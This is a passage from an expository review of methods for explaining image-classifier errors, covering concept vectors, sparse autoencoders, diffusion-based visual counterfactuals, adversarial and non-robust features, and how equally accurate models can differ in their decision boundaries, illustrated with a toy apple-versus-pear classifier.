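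The system first fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's logit gap from the features, using a sparsity penalty so that only a few features have nonzero weight. For each picture and each of these features, it sets the feature to the largest or smallest value found in a set of real images, whichever should push the classifier toward a different answer. If the edited representation crosses the linear model's boundary, an image generator turns it into a new picture, and the real classifier labels that picture. The edit counts as a verified flip if the classifier's answer changes and the feature has moved in the intended direction in the new picture's representation.

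The last two checks can change the ranking considerably. In a classifier of fireboats and lifeboats, editing a feature automatically named "hertfordshire" moved the stand-in across the boundary for 309 pictures, but only 4 of these edits were verified flips. Editing the water jet, a shortcut the researchers had planted, moved the stand-in across for 444 pictures, and 92 of those edits were verified flips.

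For freight cars, the top feature was named "bin", but the edited pictures showed that it changed the body of the car, which is a legitimate reason for the answer. The second was rail tracks, a previously unreported shortcut with 40 verified flips. The edited pictures showed that this feature stood for a view down a receding track, often with no car in it, and the classifier labeled even the empty track a freight car. The third was graffiti, which earlier work had already found.

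To repair the classifier, the first author marked the tracks feature as irrelevant to the category. The system added edited pictures, with their original labels, to the training data and trained the classifier further. Bender and colleagues averaged accuracy over four groups (each type of car with and without tracks). This average rose from 96.4% to 97.2%, which cut the error by about a fifth.

That improvement is weak evidence because the groups were small. Before the repair, the classifier misclassified one of 28 freight cars with tracks and one of 17 passenger cars with tracks. A single picture in these groups changes the average by 0.9 or 1.5 percentage points, which is more than the improvement itself. The fireboat classifier provides better evidence. Its accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on images without a water jet but only from 98.8% to 99.3% on images with one, so the repair mainly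 helped where the shortcut had caused errors.

Bender and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the track edits recomposed the whole scene instead of adding rails. A verified flip shows that the intended feature changed, but something else in the new picture may have changed the classifier's answer.

In Sharma's experiments, by contrast, no single feature seemed to decide the classifier's answer. He chose eight features with recognisable meanings and, for each, took the 50 test patches where it was strongest. Setting the feature to zero throughout the picture changed none of the answers. It reduced the correct category's lead over its strongest rival by only 0.11 on average, but removing a random feature had almost no effect. Blurring the patch where the feature was strongest, along with its neighbours, changed 22% of the answers, compared with 4.5% for the same kind of blur placed at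 random, so the features did mark important parts of the pictures.

The two studies addressed different questions. Sharma chose features that looked meaningful, while Bender and colleagues kept the ones that affected the classifier. Removing a feature tests whether the answer depended on it, while pushing it to the limit of its range tests whether a large amount of it could outweigh everything else. The number of changed answers also depends on how far the pictures lie from the boundary. A change of 0.11 can't alter the answer for an aircraft recognised by a wide margin, but it could decide a borderline case. It therefore makes sense to explain an error by reporting how much the gap changes as well as whether the answer does.

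Another likely reason is that networks spread the evidence for a property over several features, as Sharma suggests, so removing one feature leaves the rest. Bender and colleagues found signs of this when they tried to repair classifiers by deleting a shortcut's direction from the representation. Deleting the direction removed 53% of the error on one dataset and 23% on another, while retraining on edited pictures removed 85% and 71%. Suppressing groups of related features would be a fairer test of whether a property caused an answer.

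### Whether the named property is the right one

The property that caused an error may not be on the list. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, compares a similar weakness in another method to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument. Van Fraassen argued that the best explanation in a limited set may still be false, because the true one may not be in the set.

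Abid and colleagues tested this by deleting the planted property from the concept bank. For the classifier that had seen dogs only with beds, the top concepts became sofa, dog, bedclothes, muzzle and headboard. They argue that such results still hint at the cause. But for the classifier that had seen elephants only with buildings, the top concepts were horse, cow, pedestal, car and bucket, which would be hard to interpret. Even a good hint can mislead someone who doesn't know that the right concept is missing, because they might remove the sofas from the training pictures and leave the beds.

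Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, propose a way to detect an incomplete list of concepts. They imagine someone who thinks the Earth is flat and expects every move toward the North Pole to be a move away from the South Pole. Diving into the ocean brings a traveller closer to both, which reveals that the person's list lacks a concept of depth. Their measure detects an unnamed direction whose relationships with two named concepts conflict with the relationship between those two. It counts only differences that affect the model's answer.

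In simulations, the measure was significantly higher for a round Earth than for a flat one. However, a conflict between two concepts, as defined for this measure, requires at least two directions that affect the answer, and a layer that feeds a linear head with two categories has only one. The measure could help with earlier layers, but it would always be zero in the last layer of the fruit classifier, however many properties were missing from the list.

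Researchers may also attach the right name to the wrong direction. Räz argues that a set of examples doesn't fully determine what a concept means, since many properties can fit the same examples. This ambiguity makes it harder to answer the objection that a network may record a property without using it.

Suppose the fruit encoder also records redness, but the head gives it a weight of zero. A concept vector for redness could then identify red fruit perfectly, even though colour never affects the answer. The usual reply is that a counterfactual tests whether the classifier uses a property, and moving along a vector for pure redness would leave the gap unchanged. But suppose that all the red examples are typical apples with a redness of 0.9, and all the others are typical pears with a redness of 0.1. The fitted vector then points from the typical pear to the typical apple:

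(roundness, taper, redness) = (0.5, −0.7, 0.8), before scaling to length 1.

If we move the pear seen from below against this arrow by about a quarter of the arrow's length, the gap falls to zero. The change in roundness and taper accounts for the entire effect, yet the explanation would be that the fruit was too red.

Räz recommends combining several methods and using synthetic data. For example, one can fit the vector to pairs of pictures that differ only in the property. Abid and colleagues did this for blur in the skin images by blurring copies of 25 pictures. A more direct check is to recolour the photograph of the pear and see whether the gap changes.

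The naming problem also affects sparse autoencoders, because people name their features from examples too. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found that the part of an image where a feature is strongest may not contain the evidence for it. One feature was strongest on a patch of floor but responded to spilled pills and a frowning face elsewhere in the image. In one late layer, about 14% of the features they inspected showed this mismatch. The cause is self-attention, which also undermined the part-by-part explanations of birds. To find the evidence, Han and colleagues traced each feature's activity back to the input. Adding the traced patches to a blank image one by one restored the activity faster than adding the patches where the feature was strongest.

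A sparse autoencoder can also reconstruct representations well without learning features that people can describe. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 combinations of autoencoder, image network and dataset. In every combination, the autoencoder reproduced at least 89% of the variation in the representations. A language model then read captions of image patches, guessed what a feature responded to, and used the guess to predict the feature's activity in other images. The average correlation between predicted and actual activity was at most 0.43. Most other measures of interpretability disagreed with this one and with each other. The 99.8% of variation that Sharma's autoencoder reproduced is therefore not enough reason on its own to trust the names of its features.

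### How people judge imprecise concepts

Some methods present a concept as a set of similar image snippets instead of a word. *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025) studied whether people notice when such a concept is slightly wrong. A simulated AI judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger and explained each judgement with five snippets that supposedly showed what it had detected. The 33 participants decided whether they agreed with the judgement, then rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100.

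For a photograph of someone walking on tracks, a precise concept showed other people walking on tracks. A generalised concept showed people doing various things on tracks. A concept with the wrong action showed people standing on tracks, and one with the wrong relation showed people walking on, beside or away from tracks. An irrelevant concept showed people in similar clothes.

| Concept | Rating when participants agreed with the AI | Rating when they disagreed |
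|---|---|---|
| Precise | 89 | 37 |
| Generalised | 77 | 32 |
| Wrong action | 78 | 35 |
| Wrong relation to tracks | 57 | 22 |
| Irrelevant | 47 | 16 |

Participants clearly noticed when a concept left out where people were in relation to the tracks, the property that mattered most for danger. But they rated generalised concepts no higher than concepts that consistently showed the wrong action. Müller had expected a difference, because a generalised concept could mean that the AI had learned what makes a situation dangerous, while a consistently wrong action suggests a fault.

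People who investigate an error already disagree with the classifier. When participants disagreed with a judgement, their ratings of precise, generalised and wrong-action concepts no longer differed significantly. They also rated precise concepts for judgements they disagreed with lower than irrelevant concepts for judgements they agreed with, partly because the instructions allowed them to consider whether the judgement was correct. The study didn't test whether people would spot a wrong concept if asked to look for one.

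## Generating images that cross the boundary

Concept vectors and sparse autoencoders can explain an error only by a property already on a list. Another approach is to change the photograph until the classifier gives a different answer, then have a person compare the two pictures. For the pear seen from below, the ideal result would be a nearly identical photograph that the classifier labels a pear. If the only visible difference were a slightly longer neck, the hidden neck would be a good candidate for the cause of the error.

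An image changed so that it crosses a category boundary is a visual counterfactual. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, started with two photographs that the classifier had assigned to different categories. Their program searched the second photograph for a region that, when pasted into the first, would push the classifier's answer towards the second category. Later methods generate the whole image, so they can show changes that no existing photograph contains.

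### The smallest change that flips the answer

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write the search as an optimisation problem. For the misclassified pear it reads:

minimise distance(original, new picture), subject to gap(new picture) < 0 and the new picture being realistic.

As before, a negative gap means that the classifier answers pear. When the method explains an error, the target is the true category.

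Without the realism condition, the search usually ends at an adversarial example, an image with a barely noticeable change that alters the classifier's answer. This happens mainly because images have so many pixels. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each from 0 to 255. Suppose that changing one of them by a single step moves the gap by only 0.00001 on average. Changing all of them by one step, each in the direction that lowers the gap, would be invisible but would lower the gap by about 1.5, more than enough to correct the pear. Drawing a longer neck might change 3,000 of the numbers by 100 steps each. The straight-line distance is about 388 for the invisible change and about 5,500 for the neck, so a search for the smallest change will end at the invisible one.

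Small changes to an image can make an ordinary network misclassify it. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) attacked a network trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Changing pixel values by at most 3 steps out of 255 reduced its accuracy to 3.7%.

### Keeping the search among realistic images

Most recent methods keep the images realistic by using a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. It can produce new pictures resembling its training images by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. According to *FiRe* (2026), DiME was the first method to use this process for visual counterfactuals. DiME adds noise to the photograph, then removes it step by step while the classifier's gradient steers each step towards the target category. The diffusion model tends to remove the fine speckle of an adversarial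 example along with the noise, but it can keep a longer neck, because pears in real photographs have necks.

Other methods vary this recipe. ACE filters the classifier's gradient through the diffusion model, then restores the original pixels where the picture hardly needed to change. FastDiME is a faster version of DiME, and *MaskDiME* (2026) uses the classifier's gradient to select which parts of the picture may change. DiDAE, which Bender later helped to develop, edits one learned feature at a time. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) builds the classifier into the generator, so that users can switch named concepts on and off. The resulting pictures explain the built-in classifier, so they are of limited help to someone trying to understand the errors of a different classifier they already have.

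A generator's own biases can also affect the explanation. If it was trained on few pictures of pears from below, it may turn this one towards a more usual view, and a viewer couldn't tell which changes were needed to alter the classifier's decision. Bender and colleagues point out that image editing and explanation have different aims. In an explanation, showing what the classifier used matters more than making the picture beautiful. They also argue that realistic changes can still be adversarial, because a classifier can have small irregularities among realistic images too.

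### The smooth counterfactual explorer

The smooth counterfactual explorer is designed to avoid those irregularities. It first trains a copy of the classifier to reproduce the original's outputs, a procedure called distillation. The training includes blended pictures and adversarial examples, and the copy uses smoother mathematical functions than the original, so its outputs change more gradually as the picture changes.

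For the pear from below, the search would repeat a short cycle. The program adds noise to the picture, lets the diffusion model remove it, and computes which pixel changes would lower the copy's apple–pear gap. It takes a small step in that direction and restores the original pixels wherever the change is slight. Then it runs the original classifier on the result and stops if the output is pear. To find another counterfactual, the program starts again but blocks the changes it has already used. If it lengthened the neck the first time, it must now change something else, such as the outline of the base.

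Bender and colleagues' measures include the flip rate, which is the share of pictures for which a method changes the original classifier's answer. For the non-adversarial rate, they distil a fresh copy of the classifier from different random starting weights and count how many of the successful flips also change the copy's answer.

The dominant-feature rate applies when two known features compete, such as a small tag and a large face. It is the share of pictures in which the counterfactuals change the dominant feature, divided by the share in which that feature dominates. If a feature dominates in 80% of pictures and the counterfactuals change it in 60%, the rate is 75%. A rate above 100% means the method changes the feature more often than the classifier's behaviour warrants, so a higher rate isn't always better.

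Gain measures how much the counterfactuals help to repair a classifier with a planted fault. It is the improvement in accuracy divided by the original error rate, so an increase in accuracy from 80% to 90% is a gain of 50%. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) describes a repair procedure in which a teacher selects which pairs of original and changed pictures to use for retraining. The teacher is usually another network, trained on data without the fault.

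One test used photographs of faces labelled as smiling or not smiling, in which a small copyright tag appeared in the corner more often with one label than with the other. Another used Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. In the subset that Bender and colleagues chose, the malignant samples came from one hospital and the benign ones from another, so a classifier could learn to recognise the hospital instead of the cancer. The table gives the results for ResNet-18, including the share of all pictures that flipped both the original and the copy.

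| Test | Method | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Flipped both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright tag | DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 11% | 3% |
| | FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 9% | 8% |
| | ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 19% | 38% |
| | Smooth explorer | 94.0% | 100% | 94% | 70% |
| Tissue | DiME | 93.0% | 44.6% | 41% | −4% |
| | FastDiME | 77.5% | 60.0% | 47% | 16% |
| | ACE | 56.5% | 29.2% | 16% | 7% |
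| | Smooth explorer | 53.0% | 100% | 53% | 22% |

With the copyright tag, the smooth explorer's advantage is very large. DiME flipped most of the pictures, but only about one flip in eight carried over to the copy. On tissue, the smooth explorer's advantage is much smaller than the non-adversarial rate suggests, because it found no counterfactual for 47% of the images. It flipped both models on 53% of all tissue images, compared with 47% for FastDiME. Its dominant-feature rate on tissue was 64.8%, almost the same as FastDiME's 64.5%, while ACE scored 12.8% and DiME 2.1%. On faces without a planted tag, ACE flipped both models on 97% of the pictures and the smooth explorer on only 75%.

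The researchers tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them one at a time, using artificial pictures of squares. Without smoothing, the flip rate fell from 100% to 2%. Without the diffusion model, the flip rate fell to 48.5% and the non-adversarial rate fell from 96.1% to 41.4%. So the diffusion model removes many adversarial changes, although the results for DiME show that it can leave most of them in place.

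The non-adversarial rate favours the smooth explorer because both use distilled copies of the classifier. One copy helps guide the search and another is used to score the results, so both depend on the assumption that distillation preserves what matters about the classifier. The other methods follow the original classifier's gradient and don't have this advantage. The score also can't reveal whether the assumption is wrong. If distillation lost a feature that the original classifier used, the search would tend to avoid that feature, and this would raise its score.

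Gain is a more independent check because it doesn't involve the scoring copy. Ranking the four methods by gain gives the same order as ranking them by non-adversarial rate for the copyright tag, and nearly the same order for tissue. Flips that carry over therefore seem more useful for repair. But the repair targets one planted shortcut, so a method that correctly revealed a different weakness of the classifier would show no gain.

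### Whether an adversarial change can be a faithful explanation

Bender and colleagues treat the non-adversarial rate as a measure of fidelity, or how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. In their view, a change that flips the classifier's answer but not the copy's exploits a local irregularity that doesn't represent how the classifier's answers vary more broadly. It would mislead anyone who took it as an explanation of the model.

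The objection is that an adversarial change passes the usual test of faithfulness, because making it does change the classifier's output as stated. The copy is a different model, and an explanation of the classifier's mistake doesn't become false because the copy's answer stays the same. On this view, the non-adversarial rate mixes up faithfulness with intelligibility, which is whether people can make sense of an explanation.

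A similar mix-up can occur with easily visible changes. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows a counterfactual for a smile classifier that made a watermark stronger and left the mouth unchanged. The paper labels this counterfactual "false" because the smile should have changed, but also treats it as a hint that the classifier relied on the watermark. If the classifier did, the counterfactual was an accurate explanation of a bad classifier.

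A better reason to distrust adversarial changes as explanations of errors is that nearly every picture has one close by, including the pictures that the classifier gets right. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Crawford and colleagues, changes of up to 8 steps left the network with 0.7% accuracy. An invisible speckle that corrects the label of the misclassified pear therefore doesn't distinguish it from correctly classified pears, which a similar speckle could make the classifier call apples. The speckle shows how fragile the answer was, but it probably doesn't explain why the classifier got this pear wrong and the others right, whereas a hidden neck might.

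This defence of the smooth explorer is about which explanation to choose, not whether the explanation is true. It seems clearest to report separately whether a change flips the original classifier's decision, whether it does the same to copies, and whether people can see it, so that users can decide which of these they need. Someone fixing one deployed classifier has good reason to care about a quirk that no copy shares, but someone studying what the classifier learned from its training data does not.

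### What adversarial patterns contain

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many adversarial changes contain real information about the categories, which makes the dispute matter more. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the true label, and robust if it still does after an adversary has made the worst small change to the picture. They claim that photographs contain many useful features that aren't robust, and that classifiers learn them because training rewards anything that predicts the label.

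In their main experiment, they took each photograph in the training set, chose a label at random, and changed the picture imperceptibly until an existing classifier gave that label. A photograph of a pear might now be labelled apple, for example, so to a person the whole set looks mislabelled. They then trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. If the imperceptible changes were meaningless, the new classifier should do no better than chance.

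On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, the new classifier got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training. In a harder version, the researchers assigned the wrong labels by a fixed rule, so that everything visible in the pictures pointed consistently to a wrong answer, and the new classifier still got 43.7% right. They concluded that as long as models rely on such features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical study, supports this view. It suggests that people may miss these features because human eyesight is less acute than the models' perception, or because the patterns are too fine and too widely spread over the picture to grasp.

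*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on five sets of medical images and supported the claim that the features predict labels. On tissue slides, a network that learned only from the invisible changes reached 59% accuracy, where chance is 11%. Training a network to resist small changes, so that it relied mainly on robust features, lowered its accuracy on the slides from 89% to 76%. But on test images altered with blur, noise and similar defects, the resistant network scored 46% and the ordinary one 25%. The invisible features evidently help under familiar conditions and can fail badly under new ones. A network might misclassify a slide from a different scanner for this reason, and an explainer that hides such features would miss the cause.

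Other results limit how much non-robust features can explain. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether these features are useful outside ordinary classifier training. They trained several kinds of network on pictures in which only the non-robust features matched the category, then fitted a linear head to each network's representation. On small photographs in 200 categories, an ordinary classifier reached about 65% of the accuracy it had after training on normal pictures, while a diffusion model reached 14%. With robust features, both reached more than 85%. Li and colleagues regard non-robust features as shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

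If diffusion models hardly learn these features, using one to filter the changes in a visual counterfactual will probably remove the features, even when the classifier depends on them. The resulting picture looks more sensible partly because the diffusion model can't reproduce some of the evidence the classifier uses.

Crawford and colleagues found that some adversarial changes exploit quirks of one network's weights, while others alter features that similarly trained networks have also learned. They trained four more networks in the same way as the attacked one, from different random starting weights, and measured how much each change shifted the four networks' joint output. They compared this shift with the difference in joint output between real pictures of the two categories. When no pixel value changed by more than 1 step, 51% of the successful changes shifted the joint output by less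 than a twentieth of that difference, which marked them as quirks. With changes of up to 8 steps, only 0.1% were quirks, and nearly all the rest altered shared features.

The quirks were also fragile. In another test, the researchers made adversarial changes that were designed not to carry over. When they slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured the pictures, the classifier returned to its original answer for 86% of them, whereas it kept the wrong answer for 95% of pictures with ordinary adversarial changes.

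So a test on copies can identify quirks, but it can't show whether people will see a change. An invisible pattern that predicts the label may flip a copy's prediction as well as the original's. It would then count as non-adversarial, which makes the measure's name misleading. The results also suggest that quirks are most common among the smallest changes, which a search for the nearest counterfactual selects. Misclassified images tend to lie close to the boundary, so their counterfactuals may be especially likely to depend on quirks.

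Making counterfactuals more plausible can also hide what the classifier used. In *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025) repeated the mislabelling experiment with changes that altered few pixels and moved each picture closer to real examples of the target category. They used photographs of land birds and water birds, most with a matching background. A network trained on the changed pictures with the wrong labels got 86.5% of ordinary test pictures right, almost as many as a normally trained network. On the group with the lowest accuracy, it scored 76%, compared with 65% after normal training and 57% to 63% after training on less plausible changes.

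The new network relied on the background less, which is good for anyone who wants a better bird classifier but less reassuring for anyone trying to explain the original one. The original presumably relied on the background, so a complete account of its answers should have passed some of that reliance on to the new network. The plausibility requirement may have filtered out part of the original's evidence.

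### Reflecting an image in the boundary

A different way to keep the explanation close to the classifier is to choose the counterfactual in representation space and only then draw it. Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, treat the boundary between two categories as a mirror. Their method, Mirror-CFE, moves the representation straight towards the boundary and out the other side:

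new point = old point − 2k × distance × unit weight vector.

Here the distance is the logit gap divided by the weight vector's length, as before. The paper's formula uses the gap itself, which is right only if the weight vector has length 1. k runs from 0 to 1. The pear from below starts at (0.8, 0.4), reaches the boundary at (0.64, 0.52) when k is 0.5, and arrives at its mirror image, (0.48, 0.64), when k is 1. The gap there is −1.0 instead of 1.0, so the probabilities of apple and pear have swapped.

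A decoder then turns each point on this path into a picture, and the sequence can run as an animation. The original classifier serves as the encoder and never changes. Training rewards the decoder for pictures that look real and that the classifier maps back to the intended point. When Chowdhury and colleagues rewarded pictures for staying close to the original, the decoder learned to make adversarial examples. They instead rewarded the decoder for keeping distances between pictures roughly proportional to distances between their representations. The probabilities the classifier assigned to the pictures were within 3 percentage points of the intended ones on average, for digits, clothing and blood cells.

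The first image past the boundary often looked unchanged. The method did add sleeves to a T-shirt as it became a pullover, but Chowdhury and colleagues judged the first label flip to be adversarial in the other clothing examples and the blood-cell example they displayed. In those examples, visible changes appeared only closer to the mirror image.

They also tested for adversarial changes by blurring each counterfactual and checking whether it kept its new label. About 99% of the first flips did in all three datasets, including those whose displayed examples looked adversarial. On blood cells, images from an ordinary adversarial attack passed at the same rate, so passing this test is weak evidence that people can see a change.

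Unlike most work on visual counterfactuals, the paper examines a few real errors. In one, the classifier labelled a coat a shirt. The animation gradually removed the coat's checked pattern, and since many shirts in the dataset are checked, Chowdhury and colleagues thought the mistake reasonable. A simple test would be to remove only the pattern from the original picture and see whether the label changes. In another, the classifier mistook a 4 for a 9. The label was supposed to flip at k = 0.5, but the top of the digit opened when k was nearly 0.8, and the probability of 4 then rose sharply. An animation can therefore show its most striking change well after the intended crossing.

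*Linking in Style* (Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube, 2024) connects the classifier to an existing generator, StyleGAN-XL, which produces pictures from lists of numbers called style codes. The researchers generated 5,000 pictures for each of several categories, recorded the classifier's representation of each picture, and fitted a linear formula that predicts the style code from the representation. They can then move a representation towards another category and have the generator draw the result. They have done this only for generated pictures, so the method can't yet explain an error on a real photograph.

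When they turned a pug into a Chihuahua this way, the pictures on either side of the boundary looked the same, although the predicted probability changed abruptly between them. To find out what was changing, they used a program that outlines and measures parts of the animal. The ears grew steadily along the whole path, while brightness levelled off after the boundary. As a Border collie turned into a Chihuahua, its head, eyes and body became brighter around the boundary.

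An abrupt change in probability doesn't mean that something important changed in the image at that point, because larger weights in the head make the probability change faster without moving the boundary. The predicted class can flip after a very small change in the image, because the boundary is just where the evidence accumulated along the path becomes enough to change the prediction. Measuring the trend along a path, as Wehrheim and colleagues do, is therefore more informative than comparing the images just before and after the boundary.

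### Whether counterfactual images help people

In 2019, Goyal and colleagues found that people learning to tell bird species apart did better when they saw counterfactual regions in addition to training pictures. This shows that the regions helped them learn about birds, but not that they understood the classifier.

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, directly tested how well people understood a classifier. They generated pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks, called Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. In the training pictures, colour and block shape also varied with the type of animal, while background and posture did not. Participants had to say which of five attributes were relevant to the classifier, so the researchers could mark their answers right or wrong.

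One group saw counterfactuals, another saw concepts found by a program, and a third saw only 50 ordinary pictures sorted by the classifier's score. Of the 240 people who completed the study, 192 gave usable answers.

| Attribute | Counterfactuals | Sorted pictures | Discovered concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | 100% | 85.9% | 45.8% |
| Colour | 82.3% | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | 90.3% | 93.0% | 32.2% |
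| Background | 79.0% | 95.8% | 18.6% |
| Posture | 71.0% | 70.4% | 32.2% |
| Overall | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |

The overall difference between counterfactuals and sorted pictures was not significant. Counterfactuals helped people notice the role of colour, which was hard to find in the sorted pictures, but made them worse at judging whether the background mattered. The background changed faintly in the counterfactuals, about a tenth as much as the animal's colour. Twenty-one participants mentioned this change, and 12 of them decided that the background mattered.

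Those 12 may have been partly right. The classifier was an invertible network, which can turn any representation back into a picture exactly, so the faint change couldn't have come from a separate generator. When the researchers altered only the background, 2.6% of the classifier's answers flipped, compared with 3.9% for block shape, which counted as relevant. They treated the background as irrelevant because its effect had no consistent direction. The participants had seen something true of the model, but a few pictures couldn't support the general rule they inferred.

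Later studies have mostly used easier tests. For *DiG-IN* (2023), 30 people compared counterfactual images from two methods, after the researchers excluded cases where either method failed to produce a confident flip in the classifier's prediction. Such comparisons can show which images people prefer, but not whether people can predict the classifier's next mistake.

The most relevant work for errors is *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022), which found only a handful of papers that had tested image counterfactuals on people. It describes an earlier experiment with sketches in which explanations made a difference only when the system had misclassified the drawing. Typical examples of a category improved people's understanding of the system, but comparisons with other categories did not. The paper's own participants made counterfactuals by changing misclassified pictures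 so that the computer would get them right. Instead of looking for the smallest change, they made larger edits that brought the picture closer to a typical member of the correct category.

For the pear seen from below, people would probably draw a whole neck, whereas an optimiser would stop as soon as the classifier's answer changed. Mirror-CFE's more distant pictures, and methods that favour one large change over many faint ones, come closer to what people do. Papers on new methods still seldom test for this. In *CounterFlow*, Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026) present a faster generator that works directly on pixels, and they judge it by how realistic its pictures look and how often those pictures change the classifier's answer. A method could score well on both measures without helping anyone understand why the classifier called the pear an apple.

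## Equally accurate models with different boundaries

Retraining a classifier from different random starting weights usually gives a model that is about as accurate but has somewhat different boundaries. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. This is a problem for any explanation based on one model's boundaries, because a retrained classifier might make the same mistake for a different reason.

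### A second head for the pear

Suppose we keep the fruit encoder but replace its head with one that ignores taper:

gap = 5 × roundness − 3.5.

This roundness-only head gives the typical apple a gap of 1.0 and the typical pear a gap of −1.5, so it classifies both correctly. Like the original head, it misclassifies the pear from below as an apple, with a gap of 0.5. The two heads give different labels to fruits that are both round and strongly tapered, such as one at (0.8, 0.8), and to some that are neither, such as one at (0.6, 0.3). If a test set contains few of these fruits, the heads will be about equally accurate on it.

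The new weight vector, (5, 0), is as long as the original, so the pear now lies 0.5 ÷ 5 = 0.1 from the boundary, half as far as before. The table shows how changes to the pear affect each head.

| Change to the pear from below | New position | Original gap | Roundness-only gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.80, 0.40) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Raise taper to the typical pear's | (0.80, 0.80) | −0.2 | 0.5 |
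| Lower roundness a little | (0.69, 0.40) | 0.56 | −0.05 |
| Lower roundness further | (0.54, 0.40) | −0.04 | −0.8 |
| Go halfway to the typical pear | (0.60, 0.60) | −0.4 | −0.5 |

The explanation "it didn't taper enough" is accurate for the original head but not for the roundness-only head, although both made the same mistake on the same photograph. Making the pear slightly less round corrects only the roundness-only head. Moving it halfway to the typical pear corrects both, but that is a larger change than either head needs.

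### How often a nearby change flips the answer

Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, measured how much such differences matter in real models. They took pretrained encoders, including ResNet-50 and ViT for images and BERT for text, kept their weights fixed, and trained a linear head on top of each. The tasks were recognising simple shapes, handwritten digits and pneumonia in chest X-rays, judging whether film reviews were positive, and sorting films into two groups by poster and plot summary.

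For each example, a program then searched for a nearby point in representation space with a different answer. It chose the category with the second-highest logit as the target and took small steps that raised the target's logit. Whenever a step went beyond a fixed radius from the starting point, the program moved the point back to that radius. It stopped when the answer changed or it reached the step limit. The flip rate is the share of examples whose answer changed.

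For each dataset, the researchers compared the two encoders that were closest in accuracy. On MNIST's handwritten digits, ResNet-50 and ViT differed by 0.01 in accuracy but by 65 percentage points in flip rate. On the other four datasets, flip rates differed by 15 to 53 points, while accuracy differed by at most 0.02.

The 65-point difference is hard to interpret because the scale of a representation is arbitrary and the search used the same radius for both encoders. The ranking of models stayed broadly the same when Gemou and colleagues changed the radius, but they changed it for all encoders at once, which doesn't correct for differences in scale between encoders.

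They proposed two predictors of whether a search would succeed. The first is the gradient-based estimate of the distance to the runner-up's boundary, and the second is data support, measured as the distance to the 20th-nearest example of the target category, so a smaller distance means more support. On held-out test examples, accuracy and training loss explained little of the variation in flips. Distance to the boundary explained much more, and adding data support improved the predictions further. The result for distance partly follows from the search method, since a search confined to a fixed radius can't reach a flat boundary beyond it.

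Data support also matters for judging where a search ends. Gemou and colleagues call a flip supported if it ends close to real examples of the target category, and unsupported if it ends in a region with few of them. Suppose a flip counts as supported if it ends within 0.4 of the typical pear. The original head's nearest crossing, (0.64, 0.52), is 0.37 from the typical pear, so a flip just beyond it is supported. The roundness-only head's nearest crossing, (0.7, 0.4), is 0.5 away, so that flip is unsupported, even though it changes the fruit less.

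In the experiments, models with more flips generally also had more supported flips. Chest X-rays had fewer supported flips and more searches that failed altogether, perhaps because healthy and infected lungs look similar.

### Retraining only the head

Heads trained on the same frozen encoder all receive the same representations, so comparing them avoids the problem of scale. Gemou and colleagues trained several heads on each encoder, changing only the random starting weights. The table gives the largest differences between heads for 6 of their 23 combinations of data and encoder, in percentage points.

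| Data | Encoder | Difference in accuracy | Difference in flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | ResNet-50 | 1 | 12 |
| Digits | ViT | 1 | 22 |
| Film reviews | BERT | 0 | 33 |
| Chest X-rays | ViT | 0 | 6 |
| Chest X-rays | DINOv2 | 14 | 36 |
| Posters and plots | ViT and RoBERTa | 2 | 59 |

The flip rate varied by 6 to 59 points across combinations, usually with little change in accuracy. The DINOv2 heads for chest X-rays are an exception. Their accuracy differed by 14 points, so they were not equally good models.

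Some of this variation is probably avoidable. A linear head trained with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so different starting weights should lead to the same boundary if training continues long enough. Training ran for at most 100 passes through the data and stopped early based on validation accuracy, so many heads may not have reached that solution.

The search itself may have added more variation, because it raises the target's logit instead of reducing the gap. With a linear head, the search moves in a straight line along the target category's weights. Adding the same numbers to every category's weights changes this direction but not the gaps, so two heads with identical boundaries can have different flip rates. For example, if the fruit head always gave pear a logit of 0 and put the whole gap formula into the apple logit, the search for a pear would have no direction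 to move in.

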